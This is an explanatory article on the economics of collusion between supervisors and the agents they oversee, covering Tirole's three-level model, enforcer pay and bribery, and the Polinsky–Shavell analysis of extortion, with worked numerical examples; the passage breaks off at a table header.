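# Collusion between supervisors and the agents they oversee: why monitors are paid off and how incentive schemes try to prevent it

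## Why a supervisor and an agent can both gain from a bribe

Supervisor–agent collusion is a hidden agreement between someone paid to check on others and the person or firm being checked. They agree to change the report, or the conduct behind it, at the expense of the party that paid for the check. Economists have studied the problem since 1974, at first as a question of what to pay police and other enforcers, and since the mid-1980s as a general problem of organisations. A prominent case is regulatory capture, in which a public agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, treats capture as collusion between agency and firm, and ranks the modelling of it among Tirole's most significant advances.

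### The three parties

The principal wants the work done and sets the contracts. The agent does the work, or owes the payment, and knows things about it that the principal does not. The supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. For instance, a train company cannot check every passenger itself, so it sends a ticket inspector to look for those who have not paid.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, listed nine such trios, including a manager, a foreman and a worker; a restaurant owner, a maître d'hôtel and a waiter; a government, its defence department and a contractor; and the economics profession, a PhD adviser and a student. In each, the supervisor in the middle can cover for the agent by overstating the agent's effort, overrating the work, or understating the opportunities the agent had.

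Hidden transfers make covering for the agent worthwhile. A hidden transfer is anything of value that passes between supervisor and agent and that the principal cannot see or cannot prove. Tirole contrasts these transfers with overt rewards, which all three parties can observe and write into their contracts. If every reward were overt, the principal could get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, since a supervisor whose pay didn't depend on the report would have no reason to lie. The wage would only need to match what the supervisor could earn elsewhere, and the principal could pay the agent according to the reports as if she had watched the agent herself.

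A supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to tell the truth once the agent offers something for a lie. Tirole gives the example of a production engineer who samples a worker's pieces for faults, while the manager sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the only rewards are those the manager sets openly, the manager can learn the result of the sample by paying the engineer's wage. If the engineer and the worker can make their own arrangement afterwards, they choose whichever report brings in the most money and split it. The manager then learns nothing, however much the engineer is paid, and would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole calls the example extreme. A manager who can observe something connected with true quality can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of the value of the inspection.

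Collusion between a supervisor and an agent differs from price fixing, in which rival sellers agree among themselves and nobody has hired any of them to report on the others. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, use "collusion" for secret side-agreements between parties at different levels of a hierarchy or in different parts of it. The term therefore also covers two suppliers who coordinate what they tell a common buyer. Unlike most victims of a cartel, a principal with a supervisor sets the supervisor's pay and can do without the supervisor if the reports turn out to be worthless.

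### A fine of 1,000

Suppose an inspector on a fixed wage finds a violation that carries a fine of 1,000. This fine is the stake, the amount the agent loses if the supervisor reports truthfully and therefore the most the agent would pay for silence. If we ignore conscience and the chance of discovery, the inspector loses nothing by keeping quiet, so any bribe between 0 and 1,000 leaves both the inspector and the offender better off. The amount depends on who bargains better. If the bribe is 400, the inspector gains 400, the offender saves 600, and the principal loses 1,000.

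If the principal pays the inspector a reward *r* for each violation reported, the inspector loses *r* by staying silent, so only bribes between *r* and 1,000 still benefit both sides. A reward of 300 rules out bribes below 300 but not those between 300 and 1,000. With a reward of 1,000, no bribe benefits both sides, because the offender would have to pay at least as much as the 1,000 fine.

The principal can often offer a smaller reward, because a bribe paid in secret loses value on its way to the supervisor. The colluders may need a go-between, or have to pay in a form that the supervisor cannot freely spend. Economists call this loss the transaction cost of collusion. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) writes it as a rate *k* between 0 and 1: if the agent pays *t*, the supervisor receives something worth only *kt*. To make up for a lost reward of *r*, the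 bribe must be at least *r*/*k*. If the agent will pay at most 1,000, no bribe can leave both better off once *r* reaches 1,000*k*. With *k* at 0.6, a reward of 600 is enough.

| Reward for reporting | Bribes that suit both if the inspector keeps the full value | Bribes that suit both if the inspector keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,000 |
| 300 | 300 to 1,000 | 500 to 1,000 |
| 600 | 600 to 1,000 | none |
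| 1,000 | none | none |

A contract that leaves no such range is collusion-proof, because no hidden agreement under it makes both colluders better off. It can still be expensive, since the principal collects a fine of 1,000 and pays the inspector 1,000*k*. If bribes lose no value when they change hands (*k* = 1), she keeps nothing, and the inspector is worth having only because people behave better when they expect a real fine. If *k* is 0.6, she keeps 400 from each fine.

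In theory, the principal could recover the rewards by cutting the inspector's wage. Suppose the inspector could earn 3,000 a month elsewhere and expects to report five violations, each worth a reward of 1,000. A base wage of minus 2,000 would bring expected pay back to 3,000. The inspector would in effect buy the job, and preventing collusion would cost the principal nothing extra. But few people can or will accept such terms, and in a month without violations this inspector would owe the employer money. Limited liability puts a floor under a party's pay, so the principal can neither fine the party without limit nor charge in advance for later rewards. With a floor at zero, the inspector expects 5,000 a month, and the principal pays 2,000 more than the job would otherwise require. How much collusion costs a principal depends heavily on this floor, or on how much the supervisor dislikes risk,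 which has a similar effect.

### Stakes that are not fines

In procurement and regulation, the stake is usually an information rent, the extra pay an agent earns because the principal does not know what the agent knows. Suppose a city wants a wall that some builders can build for 4,000 and others for 5,000, and it cannot tell them apart. To be sure of getting the wall, it has to offer 5,000, which gives a low-cost builder a rent of 1,000. If a surveyor finds and reports proof of the low cost, the city can pay 4,000 instead. The low-cost builder would therefore pay up to 1,000 for the surveyor to hide the proof, and the arithmetic is the same as for the fine.

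In Baliga's version of the model, suppose half the builders have low costs and the surveyor finds proof in 60% of those cases. Ignoring the base wage, a surveyor who never took bribes would save the city an average of 300 per wall. If the surveyor needs a reward of 600 for each proof to turn down bribes, the saving falls to 120. If bribes lose no value when the builder pays the surveyor, the reward uses up the entire saving, and the city might as well pay every builder 5,000.

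The principal has some control over the size of the rent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains the choice by comparing two kinds of contract for a regulated firm. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps whatever it saves, so it works hard to cut costs, but a firm with naturally low costs also collects a large rent. A cost-plus contract reimburses the firm for every cost overrun, which removes both the rent and any reason to economise. Even a regulator with no fear of collusion will usually settle between the two. A regulator who fears collusion has a further reason to move towards reimbursement, since a smaller rent means a smaller bribe, although the firm becomes less efficient.

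### Proof and mere claims

So far, the inspector could hide evidence of a violation but could not forge it. Information of this kind is called hard. Soft information is a claim without proof, which a supervisor can make up as easily as suppress.

The distinction determines whether a simple reward is safe. Baliga points out that a supervisor who is rewarded for reporting low costs gains by reporting them even after learning nothing. Likewise, a reward of 600 meant to prevent bribes could lead an inspector to report passengers whose tickets are in order, or to extort money from them by threatening to do so. An innocent passenger who expects nobody to believe a denial would pay up to 1,000 to avoid the report, just as a guilty one would.

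Accounts and laboratory tests can be soft information, meaning that the people who report them can falsify them. The sociologist Melville Dalton, whose 1959 book *Men Who Manage* supplies Baliga's examples, found this at an American factory that he called the Milo Fractionating Plant. Department heads whose careers depended on a good cost record distorted the records to show one. Elsewhere in the plant, staff exaggerated costs by inventing personnel or overstating what equipment had cost. In one series of vats, the solution was about three times the ideal strength, some ten degrees too hot and flowing at twice the expected rate. Chemists sampled it at regular times every day, yet the results they wrote down met the laboratory ideal on every point. This is good evidence that measurements can be soft, but weaker evidence of collusion, because Baliga does not say what, if anything, the chemists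 received in return.

### Favours in place of cash

Tirole treated hidden transfers as money for convenience, but he thought that most of them took other forms in practice, because money can serve as evidence. A PhD student who pays an adviser for a warm reference leaves evidence against both of them, whereas in some countries students customarily do research for their advisers or even write their papers. A defence contractor that hires the official who used to deal with it can always say it hired the official for their talent, and sometimes the talent is real. The principal may therefore see the transfer and still be unable to show that it was a bribe.

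Much of Tirole's evidence came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, whose 1963 book studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information about a workshop from its foreman. Foremen mostly sided with their employees, and the technical engineer protected the privileges of the maintenance workers. In return, the workers a foreman defended made less trouble, and when things went wrong they blamed the higher levels instead of him. Tirole adds that workers can do a foreman other favours, such as not striking and not taking complaints to his superiors.

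Defence contractors and government staff did each other favours. Contractors gave jobs to civil servants they had dealt with, took the blame for failures by government staff, and kept quiet about government decisions they thought were wrong. Tirole cites cases in which a company did a plainly unsatisfactory job and the government then gave it a very desirable new programme.

The usual assumption that *k* is below 1 may fail when the bribe is a favour. Cash loses value when people have to hide it, which keeps *k* below 1. But workers may give up almost nothing by keeping a workshop calm, while the foreman may value the calm highly, and then *k* is above 1. If a favour that costs the agent 1,000 is worth 1,500 to the supervisor, a reward of 1,000 no longer closes the range of bribes both would accept. Favours are hard to scale, though, because a worker can refrain from complaining only so much.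 A stake of several million probably calls for something larger.

Courts won't enforce a bribe agreement between a supervisor and an agent, so the two need another reason to keep their promises. Tirole's main explanation is that they deal with each other repeatedly. A foreman who betrays the crew still has to work with it afterwards. In short relationships, honour, custom and reluctance to hurt someone face to face can also make them keep their promises. Long acquaintance, which normally helps a supervisor understand the work, therefore also makes it easier for the two to collude.

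This evidence, part of which Tirole called casual, shows that supervisors often cover for the people below them. But it does not measure what the principals lost, and it is hard to tell from it whether supervisors were exchanging favours or acting out of sympathy. Tirole counts mutual affection among the possible transfers, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. He also argued that visible collusion understates the problem, because organisations that expect collusion have already reduced what they ask of supervisors. Hardly any firm, for example, asks a foreman to estimate each worker's effort, and many leave him only impersonal rules to apply.

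### What a principal can change

The example of the fine points to five levers.

- Raise the supervisor's reward for reporting. This lifts the bottom of the range of workable bribes. The difficulties are the expense and, where information is soft, false reports.
- Lower the stake, which brings down the top of the range. A smaller fine deters fewer people, and a smaller rent usually goes with weaker incentives to work. In Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, the principal's best contract uses this lever together with the first.
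- Raise the cost or risk of the hidden deal. If *k* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the necessary reward falls from 600 to 300. Tirole mentions bans on payments between supervisor and agent, frequent changes of post, and the use of consultants, who have little time to build up a relationship with the firm but who are expensive and often see less.
- Add another supervisor. Mookherjee describes external auditors who cross-check internal ones. The second supervisor may also have a price, and Tirole remarks that countries with a special police force to watch the police have not solved everything.
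- Make the colluders distrust each other. Each of them relies on the other to keep a secret bargain, and Bouvard and colleagues describe how a principal can curb collusion by creating a conflict of interest between the two. The bribe then has to cover the risk of betrayal as well as the lost reward.

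## Paying enforcers to stay honest, 1974 to 2001

Economists studying corrupt enforcers began by looking at their pay. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed two remedies for bribery. An employer can pay enforcers so well that they fear losing the job, or the state can let them keep the fines offenders pay. Over the next three decades, other economists worked out the cost of each remedy and found that a payment large enough to stop bribery can give enforcers new reasons to abuse their position.

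### A wage worth protecting

Olken, in *Corruption Lecture 2*, reduces the wage remedy to a single condition. An honest enforcer earns the wage *w*. An enforcer who takes a bribe *b* faces a probability *p* of detection, which means losing both the bribe and the job and falling back on the wage *v* that other employers pay. With probability 1 − *p* nobody finds out, and the enforcer ends up with *b* + *w*. Honesty is at least as profitable as the bribe when

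*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*)

Rearranging gives the minimum premium over the outside wage:

*w* − *v* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b*/*p*

For a bribe of 1,000 and a detection probability of 0.2, the premium must be at least 4,000. At that level, an 80% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000 balance out, at 800 each on average. If the enforcer can hide or spend the bribe before detection, so that only the job is at risk, the required premium rises to *b*/*p*, or 5,000.

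The premium grows quickly as detection becomes less likely. It is 1,000 when the employer detects half of all bribes, 9,000 when it detects one in ten and 99,000 when it detects one in a hundred. If the employer never detects bribes, no wage is high enough to prevent them. Higher pay alone is not a safeguard in practice either. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found that after Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, officers on the roads collected more in bribes.

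The *b* in the formula is the total in bribes the enforcer could take before the next check. If the ticket inspector finds five offenders a month, each willing to pay up to 1,000, *b* is 5,000. If a monthly check uncovers that month's bribes with probability 0.2, the train company must pay a premium of 20,000 a month on top of an outside wage of 3,000. A reward of 1,000 per report would instead cost the company 5,000 a month.

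### Entry fees and pensions

Becker and Stigler proposed selling the job so that the employer doesn't overpay for the work by the amount of the premium. As Olken explains, the employer charges an entry fee equal to the premium, so the enforcer earns only the market wage overall. In the example, the enforcer pays 4,000 on joining and then receives 4,000 above the outside wage for staying honest. The fee doesn't weaken the incentive, because the enforcer has already paid it by the time anyone offers a bribe.

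The employer need not pay 4,000 in every year of a career, because an enforcer considering a bribe weighs it against everything dismissal would cost, including premiums due in later years. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Corruption Dynamics the Golden Goose Effect*, summarise the intuition that officials cheat less today to improve their chances of collecting a wage premium or a pension later.

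Suppose the employer promises a pension worth 4,000 to every enforcer who finishes their career without being dismissed. In the final year, the pension alone deters a bribe of 1,000. In earlier years the enforcer has to wait for the pension, so the employer adds roughly the interest on 4,000 to the wage, about 190 a year at a rate of 5%. Together, the pension and the extra wages are worth 4,000 to someone starting the job, so an entry fee of 4,000 recovers the full amount. Labour economists have applied the same reasoning well beyond law enforcement. Lazear argues that pay which rises steeply with age makes employees work harder, because if dismissed they would lose future rewards far above what they could earn elsewhere.

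Few people can pay a large fee to start a job, and Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, showed that low starting pay is not a perfect substitute. Suppose the employer charges no fee and instead cuts the first year's wage by 4,000. A newcomer dismissed in that year loses a pension worth 4,000 but also escapes the 4,000 pay cut, so the threat of dismissal does not deter the first bribe. In a variety of simplified cases, Akerlof and Katz found that an employer who cannot charge a fee does best to pay more in total than it needs to fill the post. Because enforcers have limited liability and can rarely pay a fee, using wages to prevent bribery is expensive.

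Even where enforcers could pay them, large entry fees would encourage the state to fire enforcers without cause, as Olken points out, because it could keep the fee, save the premium and sell the job again. In theory, the employer has a reason to set large fees. If each check costs an amount *A*, the expected cost of checking is *pA*, and the employer can bring this close to zero, while still preventing corruption, by checking very rarely and raising the premium and the fee together. With one check in a hundred, the enforcer would hand over 99,000 on joining.

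Private employers don't rely on rare checks and huge penalties either. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Katz and colleagues asked why firms spend so much on detecting dishonest employees when the simplest theories of crime imply that they should do very little monitoring. The most plausible reasons they found were legal restrictions on penalty clauses in contracts and the damage harsh punishment does to morale.

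The formula also treats the chance of detection, *p*, as fixed, although it may depend on how many colleagues take bribes. Olken considers a case in which *p* equals the share of honest people in the service. With a bribe of 1,000 and a premium of 1,000, an official expects to earn more by staying honest only if fewer than half of the service is corrupt. The same wage can therefore go with a service in which nearly everyone is honest or one in which nearly everyone takes bribes. A temporary pay rise or crackdown could then have lasting effects by moving the service past the halfway mark. Olken presented this in a 2012 lecture as a possibility on which there was not yet any evidence.

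### Letting enforcers keep the fine

Becker and Stigler's other remedy replaces the wage with payment by results. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes the proposal in detail. Private individuals and firms would investigate violations, catch offenders and take them to court, even in criminal cases. Enforcers would keep the entire fine if they won and pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost. The enforcer's reward would then equal what the offender stands to lose, so no bribe could leave both of them better off.

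The proposal had a long history. For centuries, Parliament, English towns and private firms paid bounties for catching and convicting offenders, and the Crown shared fines with the enforcer. England had no public prosecutors at the time. It gradually gave up this system during the nineteenth century, though Landes and Posner pointed to many surviving forms of private enforcement, including paid police informers and American antitrust class actions. They asked why the practice had shrunk if it was as efficient as Becker and Stigler believed.

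Their explanation is that a higher fine leads private enforcers to catch a larger share of offenders, while it would lead a well-run public agency to catch a smaller share. Catching offenders is expensive, so a government can save money by catching few of them and fining each one heavily. A private enforcer, however, is paid the fine for each conviction, so a higher fine makes it worth spending more on each case.

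Suppose an offence does 1,000 of harm, no offender can pay more than 10,000, and catching a share *p* of offenders costs 50,000*p*² per offence. A public agency that wants offenders to expect a fine of 1,000 can set the fine at 10,000 and catch one in ten, at a cost of 500 per offence. Competing private enforcers would enter the business until their costs equalled their income from fines. At a fine of 10,000, they would catch one offender in five and spend 2,000 per offence, and offenders would expect to pay twice the harm they do. Cutting the fine to about 7,070 would bring the expected fine back to 1,000, but enforcement would cost 1,000 per offence, double what the public agency spends.

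Landes and Posner prove a general version of this result, which they call the overenforcement theorem. Even at the best fine available under private enforcement, enforcers catch too large a share of offenders, and the total loss to society is greater than under ideal public enforcement. The comparison somewhat favors the public agency, because the proof assumes that catching and convicting an offender costs the same for public and private enforcers. Becker and Stigler had proposed private enforcement because public enforcers take bribes, and an agency whose officers do so cannot count on its fine of 10,000 to deter offenders as intended.

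### When honesty costs more than it brings in

Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, returned to the wage remedy and asked whether it pays for itself. They compared ways of paying tax inspectors when some inspectors are honest by nature and others are not, and the government can't tell in advance who is who. It can choose among three wages:

- An efficiency wage includes the premium needed to deter bribes.
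- A reservation wage matches what inspectors could earn elsewhere. Honest inspectors stay honest on it and dishonest ones take bribes.
- A capitulation wage is lower than the outside wage. Honest people refuse the job, and the inspectors who accept it live partly on bribes.

Besley and McLaren judged these wages by the tax revenue left after the government pays its inspectors. A made-up case shows how the ranking can change. Suppose taxpayers in a district owe 10,000 a month, and a dishonest inspector reports only 2,000 and takes 3,000 in bribes. The outside wage is also 3,000. If we ignore the cost of monitoring and anything the government saves or recovers when it catches someone, the monthly revenue left after wages is as follows.

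| Chance of detection | Honest inspectors among applicants | Efficiency wage | Reservation wage | Capitulation wage (zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | half | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | half | −5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | one in five | −5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |

With good detection, the efficiency wage is 6,000 and brings in the full 10,000 the district owes. When detection falls to 20%, the efficiency wage rises to 15,000, more than the tax owed, so the government does better by paying the outside wage and tolerating some bribery. If honest applicants are also rare, paying the outside wage prevents little bribery. The government then keeps the most revenue by paying inspectors nothing and letting them live on what they take from taxpayers.

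Later work reached similar conclusions for governments that also choose how much to monitor. Wadho (2012) argues in *Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring* that paying inspectors enough to deter bribery can become so expensive that the government would rather have more revenue than honest inspectors. In a related model, Caserta, Ferrante and Reito find that a government may profit from setting the lowest possible wage and ignoring corruption.

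These results depend heavily on using net revenue as the measure. Net revenue counts a premium paid to inspectors as a loss, although for society it is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to inspectors. It also leaves out whatever people lose by living under officials who openly take bribes. The comparison therefore explains why a government short of money might tolerate corruption, but it is weak support for recommending that it do so.

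### Inspectors who decide how hard to look

In the wage formula, the enforcer comes across offenders without having to look for them and decides only what to do about them. A real inspector also decides how hard to look, and may look partly in the hope of a bribe. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied an inspector who monitors pollution from a factory and whose pay affects corruption, pollution and effort. They found that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution.

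In a simplified example, the fine for pollution is 1,000 and the inspector receives no reward for reporting violations. If he and the factory divide the gain from a bribe equally, the factory pays him 500 each time he catches it. If the prospect of bribes makes him search hard enough to catch half of all violations, the factory can expect to pay 250 for each violation it commits.

Now the government introduces a penalty for taking bribes that costs the inspector 200 on average. Both sides still prefer a bribe. The factory pays 600, which leaves the inspector 400 after the average penalty, a fifth less than before. If his effort falls in proportion, he catches 40% of violations, and the factory expects to pay 240 for polluting. That is slightly less than before, even though each bribe is larger.

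A larger change works better if the inspector has another reason to search. Suppose the government pays him 500 for each violation he reports and raises the expected penalty for bribery to at least 500, so that no bribe is worthwhile. He earns the same 500 from each discovery as he did from bribes, so he searches just as hard and still catches half the violations. But the factory now pays the full fine and expects to lose 500, which deters pollution twice as well as under bribery. Mookherjee and Png concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to encourage monitoring and that society should eliminate it.

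In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) attribute this conclusion partly to an assumption that fines have no upper limit. They also note that Mookherjee and Png considered only bribery, and so left out the risk that a reward leads enforcers to accuse the innocent.

### What the innocent pay

Polinsky and Shavell modeled bribery and the abuse of innocent people together. In their model, an officer frames an innocent person by reporting them as an offender. They use "extortion" only for threats against innocent people, and call a demand for money from a real offender a bribe.

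With a fine *F* and a reward *r*, the offender and the officer have *F* − *r* to divide between them. If nobody ever detects bribes and both sides bargain equally well, the bribe is

*b* = *r* + (*F* − *r*)/2

With no reward, the offender pays a bribe of half the fine, so a $10,000 fine deters people no better than a $5,000 fine would if officers were honest. A reward too small to prevent bribery still makes offending more expensive because it raises the bribe. A $4,000 reward, for example, raises it to $7,000.

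Extortion weakens deterrence too, because people have less reason to obey the law if obeying it doesn't protect them. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people expect to pay $200 to officers who threaten them, committing the offence costs only an extra $800.

Polinsky and Shavell give a numerical example of the combined damage. An offence does $1,500 of harm, and a potential offender's gain from it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $2,000. Detecting offenders with probability *p* costs $10,000*p*², and nobody can pay more than $10,000. With honest officers, the best policy is a fine of $10,000 and a detection rate of 11%, which deters everyone who would gain less than $1,100.

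In the next case, officers take bribes and capture 70% of the gain from each deal. An offender who gets caught pays $7,000 instead of $10,000. An innocent person's chance of running into an officer who could frame them is 30% of an offender's chance of getting caught, and they also pay $7,000. On average, an offender pays $770 and an innocent person pays $231. Only the $539 difference now deters people from offending, less than half of the original $1,100.

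### High rewards or low ones

The government can reward officers for reporting offenders and also try to catch corrupt officers. Suppose the fine for an offense is *F*, the reward for reporting it is *r*, and the government detects a share *q* of bribes and fines both sides. Bribery continues only while *q* times the sum of the two bribery fines is less than *F* − *r*, so a reward of *F* minus *q* times that sum ends it. With all fines at $10,000 and a detection rate of 10%, a reward of $8,000 is enough.

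The government has to keep the reward low to stop officers from framing innocent people. An officer who frames someone keeps the reward unless the government finds out, in which case he returns it and pays a fine. If the government detects 6% of cases and fines the officer $10,000, framing is profitable whenever the reward exceeds about $638. Above that level, officers can also extort innocent people by credibly threatening to frame them.

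The government in this example has to choose between preventing extortion and preventing bribery, because no reward is both below $638 and above $8,000. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward is always at one threshold or the other, unless the two coincide and all corruption disappears. Between the thresholds, a higher reward raises both bribes and extortion payments. But the officer catches offenders more often than he has a chance to frame the innocent, so the higher reward increases the cost of offending on balance. Once the government has accepted some extortion, it gains by raising the reward until bribery stops.

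They worked out the best policy for two sets of assumptions about the officers.

| | Officers bargain well and can frame people easily | Officers bargain poorly and can rarely frame people |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's share of the gain from a bribe | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of facing a framing threat when innocent, compared with the chance of detection for an offender | 30% | 10% |
| Highest reward that prevents framing | $638 | $204 |
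| Lowest reward that prevents bribery | $8,000 | $9,600 |
| Best reward | $638 | $9,600 |
| Corruption that remains | Bribes of $7,546 | Extortion payments of $9,386 |

When officers bargain well, offenders already pay bribes of about three quarters of the fine, so preventing bribery adds less deterrence than it would if bribes were small. The government then does better to set a low reward, which protects innocent people. When officers bargain poorly, offenders would otherwise get away with small bribes, so a reward of $9,600 is worth paying even though the few innocent people an officer can threaten pay almost as much as the fine.

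Polinsky and Shavell recommend the highest possible fines for bribery and framing, because higher fines let the government spend less on detection. They also conclude that the government should not punish extortion. If an officer expects to be punished for extortion but can profit from framing people, he will frame them instead, and the victim will pay the full fine rather than a slightly smaller sum to the officer. A penalty too weak to stop extortion only increases what the victim expects to pay.

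Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that their advice on extortion is sensitive to their assumptions. Their model assumes that officers can put someone in a position to be framed without effort, and that victims know which officers would carry out the threat. If officers have to work to create such situations, punishing extortion makes that work less profitable. If some officers are bluffing, punishment can stop them from extorting money without leading them to frame anyone. Both conditions seem likely in many police forces, so the result is probably best read as a warning about how officers may respond to punishment.

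The case for maximum fines is also weaker outside the model. Very heavy fines do more harm when people dislike risk, and governments commonly set fines well below what offenders could pay. This leaves room to raise fines and recover some of the deterrence lost to bribery. If bribes are half the fine, raising a $100 fine to $200 restores an effective penalty of $100. But offenders who meet an honest officer then pay the full $200, and an extorting officer can demand more from the innocent.

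Another simplification is that the officials who look for bribes never take bribes themselves. If they might, the government would need to pay for their honesty as well.

### Why governments rarely pay by the case

Successful officers may be promoted sooner, but rewards for reporting are uncommon, partly because of the danger to innocent people. Polinsky and Shavell give several other reasons. Officers on commission compete for the same offenders and can spend too much effort in total, as fishers do in shared waters. They neglect work that helps the force but earns them nothing, such as passing information to a colleague who would collect the reward. Their income also becomes uncertain, so the government has to pay them more on average.

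Higher wages avoid these problems because they don't depend on the number of cases. For Polinsky and Shavell, a wage above the market rate mainly makes punishment heavier, since a well-paid officer has more to lose than his savings. The cost to society is the economic damage from the extra taxes that fund the premium. Besley and McLaren's government, which cares only about its own revenue, would count the whole premium as a cost and so give up on keeping officials honest sooner.

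An enforcer paid per detection also loses income when people stop offending. Suppose 100 people travel without a ticket when an inspector checks one passenger in ten, so he catches 10 of them. If he checked half of the passengers, word might spread until only 10 people still dodged the fare. He would then catch 5, earning half as much for five times the work. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a study of monopoly enforcers rewarded per detection, credits Polinsky with pointing out in 1980 that such enforcers may refuse to monitor intensively for this reason.

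In Landes and Posner's model, each competing enforcement firm is too small to affect the number of offences, so it ignores the income its success takes from the others. The same payment per conviction can therefore produce too much enforcement when many firms compete and too little when there is only one enforcer.

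## Tirole's three-level model of collusion, 1986

Researchers studying enforcers' pay mostly took the fine as given and asked how to pay the person who collects it. In Tirole's model, the principal writes both the agent's contract and the supervisor's, so she influences how much the agent would pay for the supervisor's silence and how much the supervisor would want for it. Tirole published the model in 1986, in a revised version of his 1985 paper, and many later studies of collusion in organisations start from it.

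### Productivity, effort and evidence

An agent runs a project whose profit, before anyone's pay, is

*x* = *θ* + *e*

Here *θ* is the agent's productivity and *e* is effort, both measured in money. Productivity is either low or high, and the agent learns which before choosing how hard to work. Effort costs the agent *g*(*e*), and each further unit costs more than the last. The principal sees only the profit, so she can't tell whether low profit comes from low productivity or low effort.

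The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the agent's productivity and otherwise finds nothing. He never gets it wrong, and the agent knows what he has found. The proof is hard information, so he can hide it but cannot forge it. That leaves four possible states:

1. Productivity is low and the supervisor sees it.
2. Productivity is low and the supervisor sees nothing.
3. Productivity is high and the supervisor sees nothing.
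4. Productivity is high and the supervisor sees it.

The principal first offers the supervisor and the agent a contract each, setting their pay for every combination of profit and report. They accept or refuse before anyone knows the state. The agent then learns the productivity, and the supervisor either finds proof of it or doesn't. The two can now make a side contract, in which one pays the other to change the report or the profit. Finally, the agent works, the profit comes in, the supervisor reports, and the principal pays them both.

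The supervisor and agent sign the contract before they know which of the four states they are in, so they judge it by what they would get across all four. Both dislike risk, so the principal, who is indifferent to risk, has to offer more on average if their pay varies between states.

In a made-up example, low productivity is worth 20,000 and high productivity 24,000, and the four states are equally likely. Effort costs the agent *e*²/20,000, so an effort of 10,000 costs 5,000, and beyond that each extra unit costs more than it adds to profit. The agent could get about 9,850 elsewhere, after subtracting the cost of effort, and the supervisor could get 5,000. The supervisor's information is treated as free because the principal needs him anyway to coordinate the work, a justification Cont also uses in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*. The supervisor and agent are equally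 averse to risk. Extra money is worth steadily less to each of them as pay rises, and at 1,200 above normal pay it is worth half as much as at normal pay.

### With an honest supervisor

If side contracts were impossible, the principal's best contract in the made-up case would pay the supervisor a fixed wage of 5,000. The supervisor would report honestly, at no extra cost to the principal, because someone on steady pay needs no compensation for risk.

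| State | Effort | Agent's pay after the cost of effort | Supervisor's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low, seen | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2. Low, unseen | 8,000 | 8,800 | 5,000 |
| 3. High, unseen | 10,000 | 11,200 | 5,000 |
| 4. High, seen | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

When the supervisor has proof, the principal knows the productivity, asks for the efficient effort of 10,000 and pays the agent the same whether the project is good or bad. When the supervisor has no proof, an agent with high productivity can pretend that it is low by producing 28,000, the profit the principal expects from a poor project. This takes an effort of only 4,000, which costs the agent 800. The pay for producing 28,000 is 12,000, so the agent would keep 11,200. To get full effort, the principal has to leave the agent at least as well off for not pretending, and this is the agent's information rent.

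The principal limits the agent's rent by requiring less effort when productivity is low and unobserved. At full effort, an agent who pretended to have low productivity would receive 3,200 more than one who really had it. Cutting the required effort to 8,000 reduces this difference to 2,400. The principal loses 2,000 of profit in that state and saves 1,800 in compensation for effort, so the reduction in effort itself costs her only 200.

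In this case, the principal gains about 204 per project from having the supervisor's evidence. The evidence allows full effort on some poor projects, and it makes the agent's pay less variable, so the agent accepts lower pay on average.

### A price for silence

The contract in the table fails if the supervisor and the agent can make side contracts. In state 4 the agent gets 10,000, but would get 11,200 if the supervisor claimed to have found nothing. The agent would therefore pay up to 1,200 for that claim, and the supervisor's fixed wage gives him no reason to refuse a bribe.

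In state 1 the agent wants the evidence reported, because proof of low productivity raises the agent's pay from 8,800 to 10,000. The supervisor would keep reporting low productivity but stop reporting high productivity. A principal who kept the contract would pay an extra 1,200 in one state out of four, or 300 on average. That is more than the evidence is worth to her, so she would do better to ignore the supervisor's reports.

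To prevent side deals, the principal has to look at what the two colluders earn together. A bribe moves money between them without changing the total, and they will agree on whichever report and profit give the largest total. Write *S*₁ to *S*₄ for the supervisor's pay in the four states and *w*₁ to *w*₄ for the agent's pay after the cost of effort. Write *G* for the effort cost that an agent with high productivity saves by producing only the profit expected of low productivity. A collusion-proof contract has to satisfy three coalition constraints:

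- *S*₄ + *w*₄ ≥ *S*₃ + *w*₃ stops the pair from hiding proof of high productivity.
- *S*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ *S*₂ + *w*₂ stops them from hiding proof of low productivity.
- *S*₃ + *w*₃ ≥ *S*₂ + *w*₂ + *G* stops them from passing off high productivity as low when there is no proof of either.

The agent must also be unwilling to pretend alone, which requires *w*₃ ≥ *w*₂ + *G*. The constraint on the pair adds to this requirement only if the supervisor earns more when an unexplained profit is low, because he could then pay the agent to hold the profit down. The supervisor cannot forge proof, so the principal needs no constraint against it.

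### The collusion-proof contract

The simplest fix would be to pay the supervisor 1,200 for proof of high productivity, which matches the stake. But the supervisor dislikes risk and can't know in advance whether he will find proof, so the principal does better to offer a smaller reward and reduce the stake. In the made-up case, her best contract is as follows, to the nearest ten.

| State | Effort | Agent's pay after the cost of effort | Supervisor's pay | Both together |
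|---|---|---|---|---|
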